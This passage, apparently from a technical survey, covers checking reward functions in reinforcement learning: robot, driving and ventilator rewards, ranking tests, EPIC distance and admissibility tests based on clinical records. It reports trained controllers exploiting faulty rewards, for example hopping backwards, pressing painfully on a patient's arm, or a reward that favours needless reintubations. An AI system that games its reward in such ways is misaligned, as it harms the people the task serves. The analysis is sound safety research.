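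Repeated revision improved the policies without bringing the rewards closer to the benchmark designers' own. On ten robot-arm tasks, the researchers measured the distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's reward. Over five rounds, this distance fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in 10. This is not necessarily a fault, since closeness to the benchmark's reward did not predict success.

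More seriously, the benchmark's reward can itself be wrong. Two of the researchers watched recordings of the trained robots and rated how natural the behaviour looked. Of 67 policies for walking and crawling, 9 earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. To confirm that the scoring was at fault, the researchers wrote simple programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned comparable rewards. Two raters from the research team are a small sample, but hopping backwards is easy to tell apart from walking.

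One policy for scratching an itch on a patient's arm scored well on the benchmark's reward, even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. It did poorly on a separate score based on human preferences, but a search that ranked candidates by the benchmark's reward alone would have kept it.

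## Checking a reward before training a controller

A designer can find many faults in a reward before training, using only its formula and a few imagined trajectories. For the robot that scratched a patient's arm, the designer could have calculated the total reward for a gentle scratch and for one that causes severe pain. If the painful scratch scored as high as the gentle one, the reward was faulty. These checks take little time, and their results do not depend on the learning algorithm.

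### Ranking pairs of outcomes

People find it hard to put a number on a trajectory, but they can often say at once which of two is better. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, build a test on this. Let $G(\tau)$ be the total reward of trajectory $\tau$, and let $\tau_A \prec \tau_B$ mean that people consider $\tau_A$ worse. Then the reward should satisfy

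$$\tau_A \prec \tau_B \iff G(\tau_A) < G(\tau_B)$$

A reward that ranks even one pair in the wrong order is flawed. The flaw is serious if people feel strongly about which of the two is better.

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and studied 10 of them closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for missing details. For 9 of the 10, they could calculate the total reward in two imagined cases, one where the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one where it stays parked. Under 7 of those 9 reward functions, the case with the crash had the higher total.

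A designer can easily write such a reward by accident. Suppose the reward gives 1 point for every 100 metres of progress and deducts 30 points for a collision. The small rewards for progress add up, like those for ventilated hours in the earlier example, so a car that crashes after 5 kilometres scores 50 − 30 = 20, while a parked car scores 0.

### Indifference points

A reward can rank a crash below staying parked and still tolerate far too many crashes. To measure its tolerance, Knox and colleagues take three trajectories: a safe default $\tau_B$, a risky choice that succeeds $\tau_C$, and the same choice when it fails $\tau_A$. They then solve for the probability of success $p$ at which the gamble and the default have equal value:

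$$G(\tau_B) = p\,G(\tau_C) + (1-p)\,G(\tau_A)$$

Suppose a safe trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. These rewards rank the three outcomes correctly. But if $p$ is the probability of a safe trip, driving and parking have the same expected reward when $10p - 50(1-p) = 0$, which gives $p = 5/6$. Training would therefore favour driving over parking unless the car crashed on more than one trip in six. If trips are 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway through, that is one crash every 55 kilometres.

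None of the nine driving rewards required the car to drive as safely as a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest one, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that would have been acceptable. Knox and colleagues roughly estimated the crash rate for drunk teenagers by multiplying the rate for all 16- and 17-year-olds by 37, but an error in that estimate is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. The rewards came from research papers, not from cars on public roads, and one paper presented its task as a racing video game, to which road-safety standards don't apply.

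The calculation also shows how large a penalty has to be. If a designer wants at least 500,000 kilometres between crashes on 10-kilometre trips, each crash must cancel the reward from about 50,000 safe trips. At 10 points a trip, the penalty must be about 500,000 points.

A penalty of that size can make training harder. Early in training, a controller crashes often, so it may learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they would not solve it by lowering the penalty in the final reward. A designer can instead start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin training with a small crash penalty and gradually raise it to its full value. Either way, the final reward still reflects the intended tolerance for risk.

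### Other faults visible on paper

Of the 19 papers, 13 rewarded the car for driving in a particular way as well as for good outcomes. Some rewarded it for staying near the centre of the lane or penalised it for changing lanes. These are sensible habits, but a penalty on lane changes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 papers closely, and none of the eight stated which parts of the reward were hints about how to drive and which measured the goal. A designer who kept the two separate could add the hints in the form that Ng, Harada and Russell proved harmless.

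The study proposes eight checks. One is to look for outcomes that the reward leaves out, and another is to look for outcomes that it counts twice, as when a collision penalty and a charge for repair costs both cover damage to the car. If a trained controller does something odd, the designer can write down its trajectory, make a copy with the odd behaviour edited out, and compare the total rewards of the two versions. A higher total for the unedited version suggests that the reward has a loophole.

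Outsiders can run these checks only if a paper reports everything they need. Just one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and rules for ending a trip. Eight of the ten research teams explained how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error.

### Auditing a ventilator reward

Prasad and colleagues printed the formula for their ventilator reward, so anyone can check it. It has three features, which the text describes as penalties for long ventilation, reintubation and abnormal vital signs:

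$$\phi_1 = -\min\big(0,\ \tanh 0.1(D_t - 48)\big)\cdot 1[a_t = 1]$$

$$\phi_2 = -1[\exists\, t' > t : N_{t'} > N_t]\cdot 1[a_t = 0]$$

$$\phi_3 = -\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} 1[v < v_{\min}\ \text{or}\ v < v_{\max}]\cdot 1[a_t = 0]$$

Here $D_t$ is the number of hours on the ventilator, $N_t$ is the number of reintubations so far, and $V$ is the set of monitored quantities, each with a normal range from $v_{\min}$ to $v_{\max}$. The action is 1 for ventilator on and 0 for off. A statement in square brackets equals 1 when true and 0 otherwise. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and is 0 at 0.

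The audit below covers only the printed equation, not the code behind the experiments, so some of the faults may be misprints that never affected the controller.

**Long ventilation.** Putting a few hours into the formula shows the first problem:

| Hours on ventilator | Feature as printed | Penalty as the text describes it |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | +0.98 | 0 |
| 48 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | −0.83 |
| 72 | 0 | −0.98 |

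The text describes this feature as a penalty for more than 48 hours on the ventilator. As printed, the formula gives a bonus for ventilation during the first 48 hours and nothing afterwards. If two patients come off the ventilator equally safely, one at hour 24 and the other at hour 48, the feature gives more reward for the second. Moving the minus sign inside the brackets, to give $\min(0, -\tanh 0.1(D_t-48))$, produces the penalty in the right-hand column.

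The printed bonus appears to be a misprint for a penalty. Elsewhere, the paper interprets negative weights on this feature as favouring longer ventilation, which would be true only if the feature were a penalty.

Even the corrected penalty may not do what a designer wants, because it is zero for the first 48 hours and the other two features penalise only hours off the ventilator. If all the weights are positive, the reward gives almost no reason to wean a patient before hour 48, even one who is ready at hour 6.

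The printed test for abnormal vital signs uses "less than" twice. If the normal range for heart rate is 60 to 100, the test flags a rate of 80 as abnormal because it is below 100, and treats a rate of 130 as normal. The second comparison should presumably be "greater than".

With that correction, the feature is the fraction of monitored quantities outside their normal range. The study's list of ventilator settings and measured vital signs has 18 entries, so one abnormal reading adds a penalty of 1/18, or about 0.056, per hour. A slightly raised blood pressure carries the same penalty as a dangerously low oxygen level. With equal weights, one ventilated hour at hour 72 carries the same penalty as nearly 18 hours of low oxygen, if no other reading is abnormal. The list also includes settings and airway pressures that a patient breathing without the machine does not have, and the formula does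 not define what to enter for them.

**Reintubation.** This feature charges 1 point for every hour off the ventilator that comes before a reintubation. At a discount of 0.9 per hour, a patient who fails after 2 hours costs 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. A patient who fails after 20 hours costs

$$1 + 0.9 + \dots + 0.9^{19} = \frac{1 - 0.9^{20}}{1 - 0.9} \approx 8.8$$

Spreading the penalty over these hours stops discounting from hiding it, but also penalizes a late failure more than four times as heavily as an early one. A clinician might defend this difference if a long struggle to breathe does more harm than a short one. A designer who disagrees could apply a fixed penalty at the hour of extubation, which keeps the timing and penalizes both failures equally.

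The formula also has no time limit. If a patient needs the ventilator again ten days later for an unrelated operation, every hour of those ten days counts as part of a failed extubation. The penalty also depends on what the clinicians in the records did after extubation. A new policy might have managed the same patient differently and avoided the reintubation.

**Trading one penalty for another.** Indifference points show how the features work together. For example, a patient has been on the ventilator for 72 hours, and the controller can either wean now and risk failure or wait another 24 hours, after which weaning is certain to succeed. This comparison uses the corrected penalty for long ventilation, ignores vital signs, and assumes that the count of hours restarts after a reintubation. The study's list of state features, which describes $D$ as the consecutive duration of ventilation, supports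 this assumption.

Waiting costs about 9.1 times the weight on ventilation. Failure costs 8.8 or 1.9 times the weight on reintubation, depending on when it happens. Dividing the cost of waiting by the cost of failure gives the highest risk of failure at which weaning now still scores at least as well:

| Reintubation weight ÷ ventilation weight | Accepted risk, failure after 20 hours | Accepted risk, failure after 2 hours |
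|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any, even certain failure | Any, even certain failure |
| 7 | 15% | 69% |
| 32 | 3% | 15% |

With equal weights, the controller would remove the tube from a patient who is certain to need it reinserted. If clinicians would accept a 15% risk of reintubation to spare the patient a day of ventilation, a weight ratio of 7 matches their judgement for late failures and a ratio of 32 for early ones. No single ratio matches both, so the designer has to change the feature.

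The restarting count also creates a loophole when a patient cannot breathe alone. With a weight of 1 on each feature, leaving the ventilator on indefinitely from hour 48 incurs a discounted penalty of about 5.3. Removing the tube for one hour and putting it back incurs a penalty of at most 2, followed by another 48 hours without a penalty. The policy that maximizes this reward could therefore include a needless reintubation every two days.

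### What discounting hides

As with the sepsis reward based on SOFA, the discount factor can undo a sensible choice of weights. This table gives the share of its weight that a later harm keeps:

| Discount per hour | 24 hours away | 48 hours away | 7 days away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8% | 0.6% | 0.000002% |
| 0.99 | 79% | 62% | 18% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 95% | 85% |

With a discount factor of 0.9 per hour, a harm 48 hours away needs about 157 times the weight of an immediate harm to count equally. A harm a week away has practically no effect at any plausible weight. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 solves most of this, but it makes the reintubation penalty more uneven. The penalty for a failure after 20 hours would then be 18.2, about nine times the penalty of 1.99 for a failure after 2 hours.

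Knox and colleagues calculated their totals without discounting because they regard the discount as a training aid rather than part of the goal. Undiscounted totals are the right way to check whether a reward expresses what people want, but training usually maximises the discounted total, which can rank the same trajectories differently.

Suppose a car earns 1 point per second of driving and loses 1,000 points for a crash after ten minutes. Without discounting, the drive scores 600 − 1,000 = −400, which is worse than staying parked at 0. At a discount of 0.99 per second, the ten minutes of driving are worth about 100 points and the crash subtracts 2.4, so the drive scores about +97 and ranks above staying parked. A designer should therefore check the ranking of outcomes both without a discount and with the one that training will use.

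### Scoring many pairs at once

A designer comparing several versions of a reward may want one number for how well each matches people's judgements. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It takes a person's ranking of some trajectories, ranks the same trajectories by total reward, and measures the agreement with a standard rank correlation called Kendall's tau-b:

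$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs ordered the same way in both rankings, and $Q$ is the number ordered oppositely. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

The example uses the same driving reward as above, with 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The fourth entry is a gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash, so its expected reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

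| Outcome | Expected reward | Rank by reward | Rank by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% safe trip, 10% crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four outcomes make six pairs. Five are in the same order, and the sixth, the gamble and the parked car, is reversed. There are no ties, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

The coefficient counts every pair equally, which is a weakness in safety-critical work. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs, so a reward that reverses one pair scores (65 − 1)/66 = 0.97. The score is the same whether that pair is a trivial difference in comfort or a choice between parking and a one-in-ten chance of a crash. A designer should read the list of reversed pairs as well as the score.

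Muslimani and colleagues recommend using varied trajectories, because similar ones may miss faults that appear in other situations. They generated theirs by partly training controllers on different rewards, though recordings of people would also work. In a small grid world, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200, but a hospital ward has many more kinds of situation. Muslimani and colleagues also prove that both trajectories in a pair must start from the same distribution of initial states. Otherwise, a harmless addition to the reward, of the kind Ng, Harada and Russell described, can change the ranking.

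A study tested whether the score helps designers by asking 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for the grid world. Participants chose the reward that trained the better policy 65% of the time without the score, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a plot of the two rankings. They also reported less mental effort. They appeared to choose faster with the score, but the difference was not statistically significant and did not include the time an expert needs to rank the trajectories. In this study, the ranking came from the task's own performance measure, not from a real expert.

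In a follow-up with a harder task, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. One of the researchers supplied the expert's preferences. All participants could see the total reward of each trajectory, and six also saw the coefficient. Controllers trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because the groups were so small (the standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points). Participants who saw the coefficient still revised their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

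Designers can also use the score to check rewards written by language models. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) had a language model write a reward for insulin dosing that was meant to put health risk first. Even when its instructions came from a second model that had read the true reward's code, the average coefficient over three runs was only 0.21. Equally detailed instructions produced a perfect 1.00 for a traffic task whose only goal was to maximise average speed. The reward formula therefore still needs checking even when the language model has detailed instructions.

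The same study describes an easy way to produce trajectories for people to judge. Each trajectory is represented only by its feature totals, such as the number of critical cases and the severity of a lockdown, drawn at random from plausible ranges. The two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features, which should make it easier to choose between them. Some of the combinations could never occur, and nobody has yet tested whether people can judge them sensibly.

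### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Ranking trajectories tests a reward only on the trajectories listed. A reward distance compares two reward functions across many single transitions, without training a policy. The best-known is EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020).

Subtracting one reward from the other would not work, because two rewards can give very different numbers and still have the same best policy. EPIC first converts each reward to a standard form:

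$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random. If a designer has added $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, the averages contain the same terms with opposite signs, so the addition cancels. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions and converts it to a distance:

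$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change its correlation with another reward, so it does not change the distance between them. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

Measuring the distance between two reward functions can reveal faults that testing a trained policy would miss. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a reward that ranks them A, C, B. A controller trained on this reward goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the controller goes to C, the user's last choice. EPIC compares the faulty reward directly with one that matches the user's preferences, so it can detect the error before conditions change.

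Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits the harm. If $R_A$ is the true reward and $R_B$ the proxy, the true value lost by using the proxy's best policy is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2\,D}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward. $K$ is at least 1 and grows when the chosen transitions underrepresent those that the policies would produce. The guarantee is weak in practice. If the true reward is always +1 or −1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, no two policies can differ in value by more than 20. Even with $K = 1$, the limit falls below 20 only when the distance is under 0.125, which requires a correlation above 0.97. A large distance does not prove harm either, since two quite different rewards can share a best policy.

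The main obstacle is that EPIC needs a second reward for comparison, and designers seldom have the natural choice, the true reward, outside benchmarks. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out another difficulty with rewards learned from data. Converting such a reward to the standard form requires evaluating it on transitions unlike those it was trained on, where its values may be inaccurate. A hospital could still use the distance to measure how much an edited reward differs from a version that clinicians had already reviewed.

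### Behaviour nobody imagined

All the checks on imagined trajectories depend on someone thinking of the right trajectories, but some bad behaviour is easy to foresee. A trajectory in which the controller does nothing is always worth including, and it would have exposed the highway reward that favoured cars stopped on the ramp. A designer can also write down trajectories that end early, repeat the action with the highest reward or switch rapidly between two actions. Asking what would reset the count of hours revealed the ventilator loophole.

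Automated methods can use past failures in the same way. Before training on a new reward, *CARD*, a method covered in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, checks whether the reward ranks successful trajectories from earlier rounds above failed ones. This check can detect a failure only if an earlier controller has already produced it.

During training, a controller tries far more behaviours than a designer can list. Anyone would have correctly ranked a robot walking forwards against one hopping backwards, and the walking benchmark's reward would have failed that test, but its designers would first have had to think of a robot that hops backwards.

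## Testing a reward against records of past practice

A hospital's records show what clinicians did for thousands of patients, including in situations that no designer would think to write down. Prasad and colleagues use such records to test a proposed reward. They train a policy on the records with that reward, compare the policy's value with that of past practice, and check how precisely they can estimate the policy's value from the records.

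Comparing a reward with past practice assumes that clinicians, despite their biases, mostly pursue sensible aims. If the best policy under a new reward differs greatly from what they did, the designer may have intended that, but Prasad and colleagues think the designer more likely left out an important constraint.

The check on precision is meant to catch rewards that lead to policies researchers cannot evaluate from the records. Since nobody can try the new policy on patients, such a reward is of little use, even if it expresses the goal perfectly. Earlier research took the reward as given and looked for policies that would reliably improve on past practice. Prasad and colleagues look for rewards under which researchers could show such an improvement.

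### Rewards that make an expert nearly optimal

The comparison adapts an idea that Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance*, used for another purpose. They assume that an expert's policy falls short of the best possible one by at most $\epsilon$ under the true weights. Nobody knows the true weights, but the assumption rules many candidates out. If $\mu_E$ holds the expert's feature expectations, the consistent weights are those for which

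$$w\cdot\mu_E \ \ge\ w\cdot\mu - \epsilon \quad\text{for every achievable } \mu$$

Each achievable $\mu$ adds one linear inequality. The weight vectors that satisfy all of these inequalities form a convex set, which means that if two vectors are in the set, so is every vector on the straight line between them. Standard algorithms can search a convex set efficiently.

Huang and colleagues train the policy with the highest worst-case value across all the rewards in this set. In their illustration, an expert takes a route worth 100 under one reward and 70 under another, while a second route is worth 90 under both. With $\epsilon = 25$, both rewards are consistent with the expert's choice. Their method takes the second route because its worst case is 90, compared with 70 for the expert's route.

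Another test of the method used a grid world with five types of terrain, of which the expert had seen only four. The learned policy copied the expert's preferences among those four and never crossed the fifth. When 10% of moves went in a random direction, the policy sometimes strayed onto the unknown terrain, but much less often than a policy trained with a random weight for that terrain.

### The consistency test

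A fixed $\epsilon$ causes trouble when the scale of the reward can change. Dividing every weight by 10 shrinks a shortfall of 100 points to 10, which would pass with $\epsilon = 25$, although the best policy is the same. Prasad and colleagues use a ratio instead:

$$\frac{1}{\Delta_c} \ \le\ \frac{w\cdot\mu_b}{w\cdot\mu} \ \le\ \Delta_c$$

Here $\mu_b$ holds the feature expectations of past practice, $\mu$ holds those of the best policy for the weights $w$, and $\Delta_c$ is a threshold of at least 1. They call the two limits guardrails, which keep the new policy's value from being too far above or below that of past practice. The test assumes all values are positive.

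With exact values, the upper limit never rejects a reward. The best policy for $w$ scores at least as well under $w$ as past practice, because past practice is one of the policies compared. The ratio is therefore at most 1, while $\Delta_c$ is at least 1. Only the lower limit can reject a reward, and it does so when past practice achieves less than $1/\Delta_c$ of the best achievable value, which is 56% for $\Delta_c = 1.8$.

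Choosing $\Delta_c$ therefore means deciding how good past practice is. If clinicians achieve only half of what is possible under the true reward, a threshold of 1.8 rejects that reward, so Prasad and colleagues recommend a larger threshold when the experts may be badly biased.

The test also compares scores, not behaviour, so passing shows only that past practice looks reasonable under the reward. A constant reward passes at any threshold because it gives every policy the same value. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that every set of rewards defined by such a test includes constant ones, and they add conditions to avoid selecting one.

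### The evaluability test

Prasad and colleagues estimate the value of a new policy by reweighting recorded trajectories. For each trajectory $n$, they multiply each hour's discounted features by the importance weight of the decisions up to that hour, then sum over the hours to get a vector $\hat\mu^{(n)}$. The average of these vectors over all $N$ trajectories estimates $\mu$, and $w\cdot\hat\mu^{(n)}$ is trajectory $n$'s contribution to the estimated value.

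To turn the spread of these contributions into a lower limit, they use a result that Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved. Take $N$ independent numbers between 0 and $b$, with average $\bar V$ and sample standard deviation $s$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true mean is at least

$$V_{lb} = \bar V - s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{N}} - \frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(N-1)}$$

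An older result, Hoeffding's inequality, uses only the range and subtracts $b\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2N}$. For 1,000 numbers between 0 and 10 with a standard deviation of 1, Hoeffding's margin at 95% confidence is 0.39. The empirical Bernstein margin is about 0.17, with about half coming from each of its two terms. It is narrower because the numbers vary much less than their range allows. According to *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2024), this margin is still about 11% wider than necessary in large samples at this confidence level, because Maurer and Pontil divided the chance of error equally between two steps of their proof.

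A reward passes the evaluability test if the lower limit is close enough to the estimate. Prasad and colleagues wanted a condition in terms of the weights, so they calculate a limit for each feature separately. If $s_k$ is the standard deviation of feature $k$ across trajectories, its margin is $m_k = s_k\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)/N}$, and

$$\mu_{lb}[k] = \begin{cases}\mu[k] - m_k & \text{if } w_k \ge 0\\ \mu[k] + m_k & \text{if } w_k < 0\end{cases}$$

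To get a pessimistic value for the whole policy, the calculation uses the lower limit of the estimate for a feature that earns reward and the upper limit for a feature that incurs a penalty. Suppose a policy leads to an estimated 6 hours on a ventilator, give or take 1, and each hour has a weight of −1. The upper limit is 7 hours, which gives a value of −7. Recording the same feature as −6 with a weight of +1 gives the same value, because the lower limit is then −7.

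The test is then

$$w\cdot\mu_{lb} \ \ge\ (1-\Delta_e)\, w\cdot\mu$$

With $\Delta_e = 0.4$, the margin can be at most 40% of the estimated value. An earlier preprint, *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation* (Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez, 2019), printed this inequality reversed, which would admit only rewards whose policies are hard to evaluate.

### Where the lower limit is too strict or too lenient

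Working feature by feature makes the limit stricter than necessary. The published derivation treats the two versions as equal, but the standard deviation of a weighted sum is at most the weighted sum of the standard deviations, and usually less. If two features each have a weight of 0.5 and a margin of 2, the feature-by-feature method always gives a combined margin of 2. The true margin for the value is also 2 if the features rise and fall together, but it is about 1.4 if they are uncorrelated and 0 if they move in exactly opposite directions. The method may therefore reject a reward that could be evaluated from the records, but this simplification never causes it to accept one that could not.

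Another simplification errs on the unsafe side. Prasad and colleagues drop the last term of the bound, which contains the range $b$, and say that the threshold $\Delta_e$ absorbs it. They define $b$ as the largest value a policy could achieve. But the bound averages reweighted returns, and a large importance weight can make a single trajectory's reweighted return far larger than any achievable value.

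*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows how large the dropped term can be. The paper evaluates a policy for a simulated car from 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The reweighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but in principle one could have exceeded a billion. As a result, the empirical Bernstein bound gave a lower limit of −129,703 on the policy's expected return, which cannot be negative. A $\Delta_e$ between 0 and 1 is far too small to compensate for a term of that size.

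Thomas and colleagues solve the problem by capping each reweighted return. A cap can only lower the average of returns that are never negative, so a lower limit on the capped average also holds for the original average. They chose the cap from one-twentieth of the trajectories and calculated the limit from the rest, which raised the lower limit to 0.154. A designer who wants the evaluability test to have a real confidence level could use this limit in place of the shortened one.

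Testing many rewards also weakens the guarantee, because each test has a chance of error. For a fixed list of $M$ candidates, Maurer and Pontil replace $2/\delta$ with $2M/\delta$ in the formula. With 100 rewards and $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm rises from 3.7 to 8.3, and the main part of every margin grows by 50%. The correction is valid only if the designer trains the policies on one set of records and calculates their limits on another.

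### One query, line by line

A reward is admissible if it passes both tests. Nobody can list all the inequalities that define the consistent set, since there are infinitely many policies. Huang and colleagues therefore test one weight vector at a time with a separation oracle, which either accepts the vector or returns a cut, an inequality that the vector violates but every member of the set satisfies. A search algorithm can use the cut to rule out a whole region of weight vectors at once.

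Prasad and colleagues extend the procedure to both tests. Given weights $w$, it works as follows:

1. Train the best policy for $w$ and estimate its feature expectations $\mu$.
2. Calculate $\mu_{lb}$ from the same records.
3. If $w\cdot(\mu - \Delta_c\mu_b) > 0$, the new policy scores more than $\Delta_c$ times as much as past practice. Reject $w$ and return the cut $w\cdot(\mu - \Delta_c\mu_b) \le 0$.
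4. If $w\cdot(\mu_b - \Delta_c\mu) > 0$, past practice scores more than $\Delta_c$ times as much as the new policy. Reject $w$ and return the cut $w\cdot(\mu_b - \Delta_c\mu) \le 0$.
5. If $w\cdot((1-\Delta_e)\mu - \mu_{lb}) > 0$, the lower limit is too far below the estimate. Reject $w$ and return the cut $w\cdot((1-\Delta_e)\mu - \mu_{lb}) \le 0$.
6. Otherwise, accept $w$.

A made-up example illustrates the procedure with two desirable features and three policies. Policy A, which is past practice, has feature expectations (4, 2), policy B has (5, 3) and policy C has (10, 0). The thresholds are $\Delta_c = 1.8$ and $\Delta_e = 0.4$, the values that Prasad and colleagues used for the ventilator.

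| Weights | A (past practice) | B | C | Best | Ratio of A to best | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | B | 0.67 | Yes |
| 0.35, 0.65 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.5 | B | 0.73 | Yes |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | C | 0.60 | Yes |
| 1, 0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | C | 0.40 | No |

The ratio must be at least 1/1.8 = 0.56. The last reward ignores the second feature, which past practice had given up some of the first to obtain. Its best policy scores so far above past practice that step 3 rejects it. The cut is

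$$w\cdot\big[(10,0) - 1.8\,(4,2)\big] = 2.8\,w_1 - 3.6\,w_2 \le 0$$

or $2.8w_1 \le 3.6w_2$. For positive weights that add up to 1, this removes every reward with $w_1$ above 0.5625.

The first row also leaves out a feature, but it passes because ignoring the first feature raises the best achievable score only from 2 to 3, which the threshold allows. The consistency test detects an omission only when exploiting it raises that score by more than the threshold allows.

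The third row passes even though its best policy gives up the second feature, so whether the reward is admissible depends on the records. Policy C is worth 5 under these weights, so the lower limit for its value must be at least 0.6 × 5 = 3. If the lower limits for C's features are (7, 0), the lower limit for its value is 3.5 and the reward is admissible. If they are (5, 0), the limit is 2.5 and step 5 rejects the reward. The only difference between the two cases could be how many clinicians made decisions like policy C's.

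### The two-dimensional map

To see what the two sets look like, Prasad and colleagues simulated an agent moving around a flat map. At each step, it moves about 0.4 units up, down, left or right. The true reward is $0.5x + 0.5y$, so the agent should head for the top-right corner. They trained a policy for this reward, made the policy imperfect by adding occasional moves to the left, and recorded 1,000 trajectories. They then trained policies for many other pairs of weights, positive and negative, and tested each reward against the records.

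With $\Delta_c$ at 17 or more, about half of the candidate rewards passed the consistency test. Those that passed gave at least one coordinate a weight above 0.5, while those with large negative weights failed. At $\Delta_c = 3.0$, only the true reward passed. Only the true reward passed the evaluability test at $\Delta_e = 0.1$.

Between these extremes, the two sets overlapped a good deal, but neither contained the other. Policies that move left had tighter lower limits than policies that move down, because the records contained many accidental moves to the left and few downward ones. The evaluability test measures what the records contain, including mistakes, so it can favour a reward whose policy repeats them. In this experiment, the consistency test rejected rewards with large negative weights, which would have sent the agent the wrong way.

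The experiment is a favourable case for the tests because the recorded agent pursued the true reward and departed from it only through random slips. If every expert had the same mistaken aim, rewards with that aim would do better on the tests. The thresholds also do not transfer between tasks. A threshold of 3.0 leaves only one reward in the map task, but the much stricter 1.8 still leaves a sizeable set in the ventilator task.

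### Which of the two sets is convex

Prasad and colleagues state that both sets are convex if the solver, the algorithm that finds the best policy for given weights, is exact. In their proof, they note that each condition is a linear inequality in $w$ and then rely on the earlier argument by Huang and colleagues. But the inequalities also contain $\mu$, the feature expectations of the best policy for $w$. When $w$ changes enough, the best policy changes, and so does $\mu$.

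For the consistency test, this does no harm. If the best policy scores no more than $\Delta_c$ times past practice, neither does any other policy. Checking the best policy is therefore the same as checking

$$w\cdot\mu' \le \Delta_c\, w\cdot\mu_b \quad\text{for every achievable } \mu'$$

These inequalities are linear and no longer depend on which policy is best, so the consistent set is convex. The upper limit of the ratio never applies when the values are exact. If it did, the argument would fail.

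The set of rewards that pass the evaluability test, however, need not be convex. The test compares a policy with its own lower limit, so each reward has to meet a condition only for its own best policy, and neighbouring rewards with different best policies have to meet different conditions. The set is therefore a union of convex pieces, one for each policy.

To see this in the example with three policies, suppose C's lower limits are (7, 0) and B's are (0, 3), so the records are precise about B's second feature but give almost no information about its first. The pair (0, 1) selects B and passes, since the lower limit is 3 and the requirement is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The pair (0.5, 0.5) selects C and passes, as before. But (0.35, 0.65), which lies between them, selects B and fails, with a lower limit of 1.95 against a requirement of 2.22. All three pairs are consistent, so the admissible set is not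 convex either. For positive weights that add up to 1, it consists of two separate intervals, with $w_1$ from 0 to 0.29 and from 0.375 to 0.5625.

The cut then removes rewards that it should keep. For (0.35, 0.65), step 5 returns

$$w\cdot\big[0.6\,(5,3) - (0,3)\big] = 3\,w_1 - 1.2\,w_2 \le 0$$

This allows $w_1$ only up to 0.29, so it discards the entire second stretch, including the admissible (0.5, 0.5). A search that relies on such cuts may miss the admissible reward closest to the designer's own.

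A designer with few features can avoid the problem by training and testing a policy for each point on a grid of weights, as Prasad and colleagues did for the map. With positive weights in steps of 0.1, three features require 66 policies and ten require 92,378.

### Negative values and the added constant

Both tests go wrong when values are negative, as they are for any reward made only of penalties. If past practice is worth −4 and the best policy −2, the ratio is 2 and the reward fails the consistency test at $\Delta_c = 1.8$, although the new policy is better by only 2 points. Such a reward always fails the evaluability test. For a policy worth −10, the lower limit would have to be at least −6, but a lower limit cannot be above the estimate.

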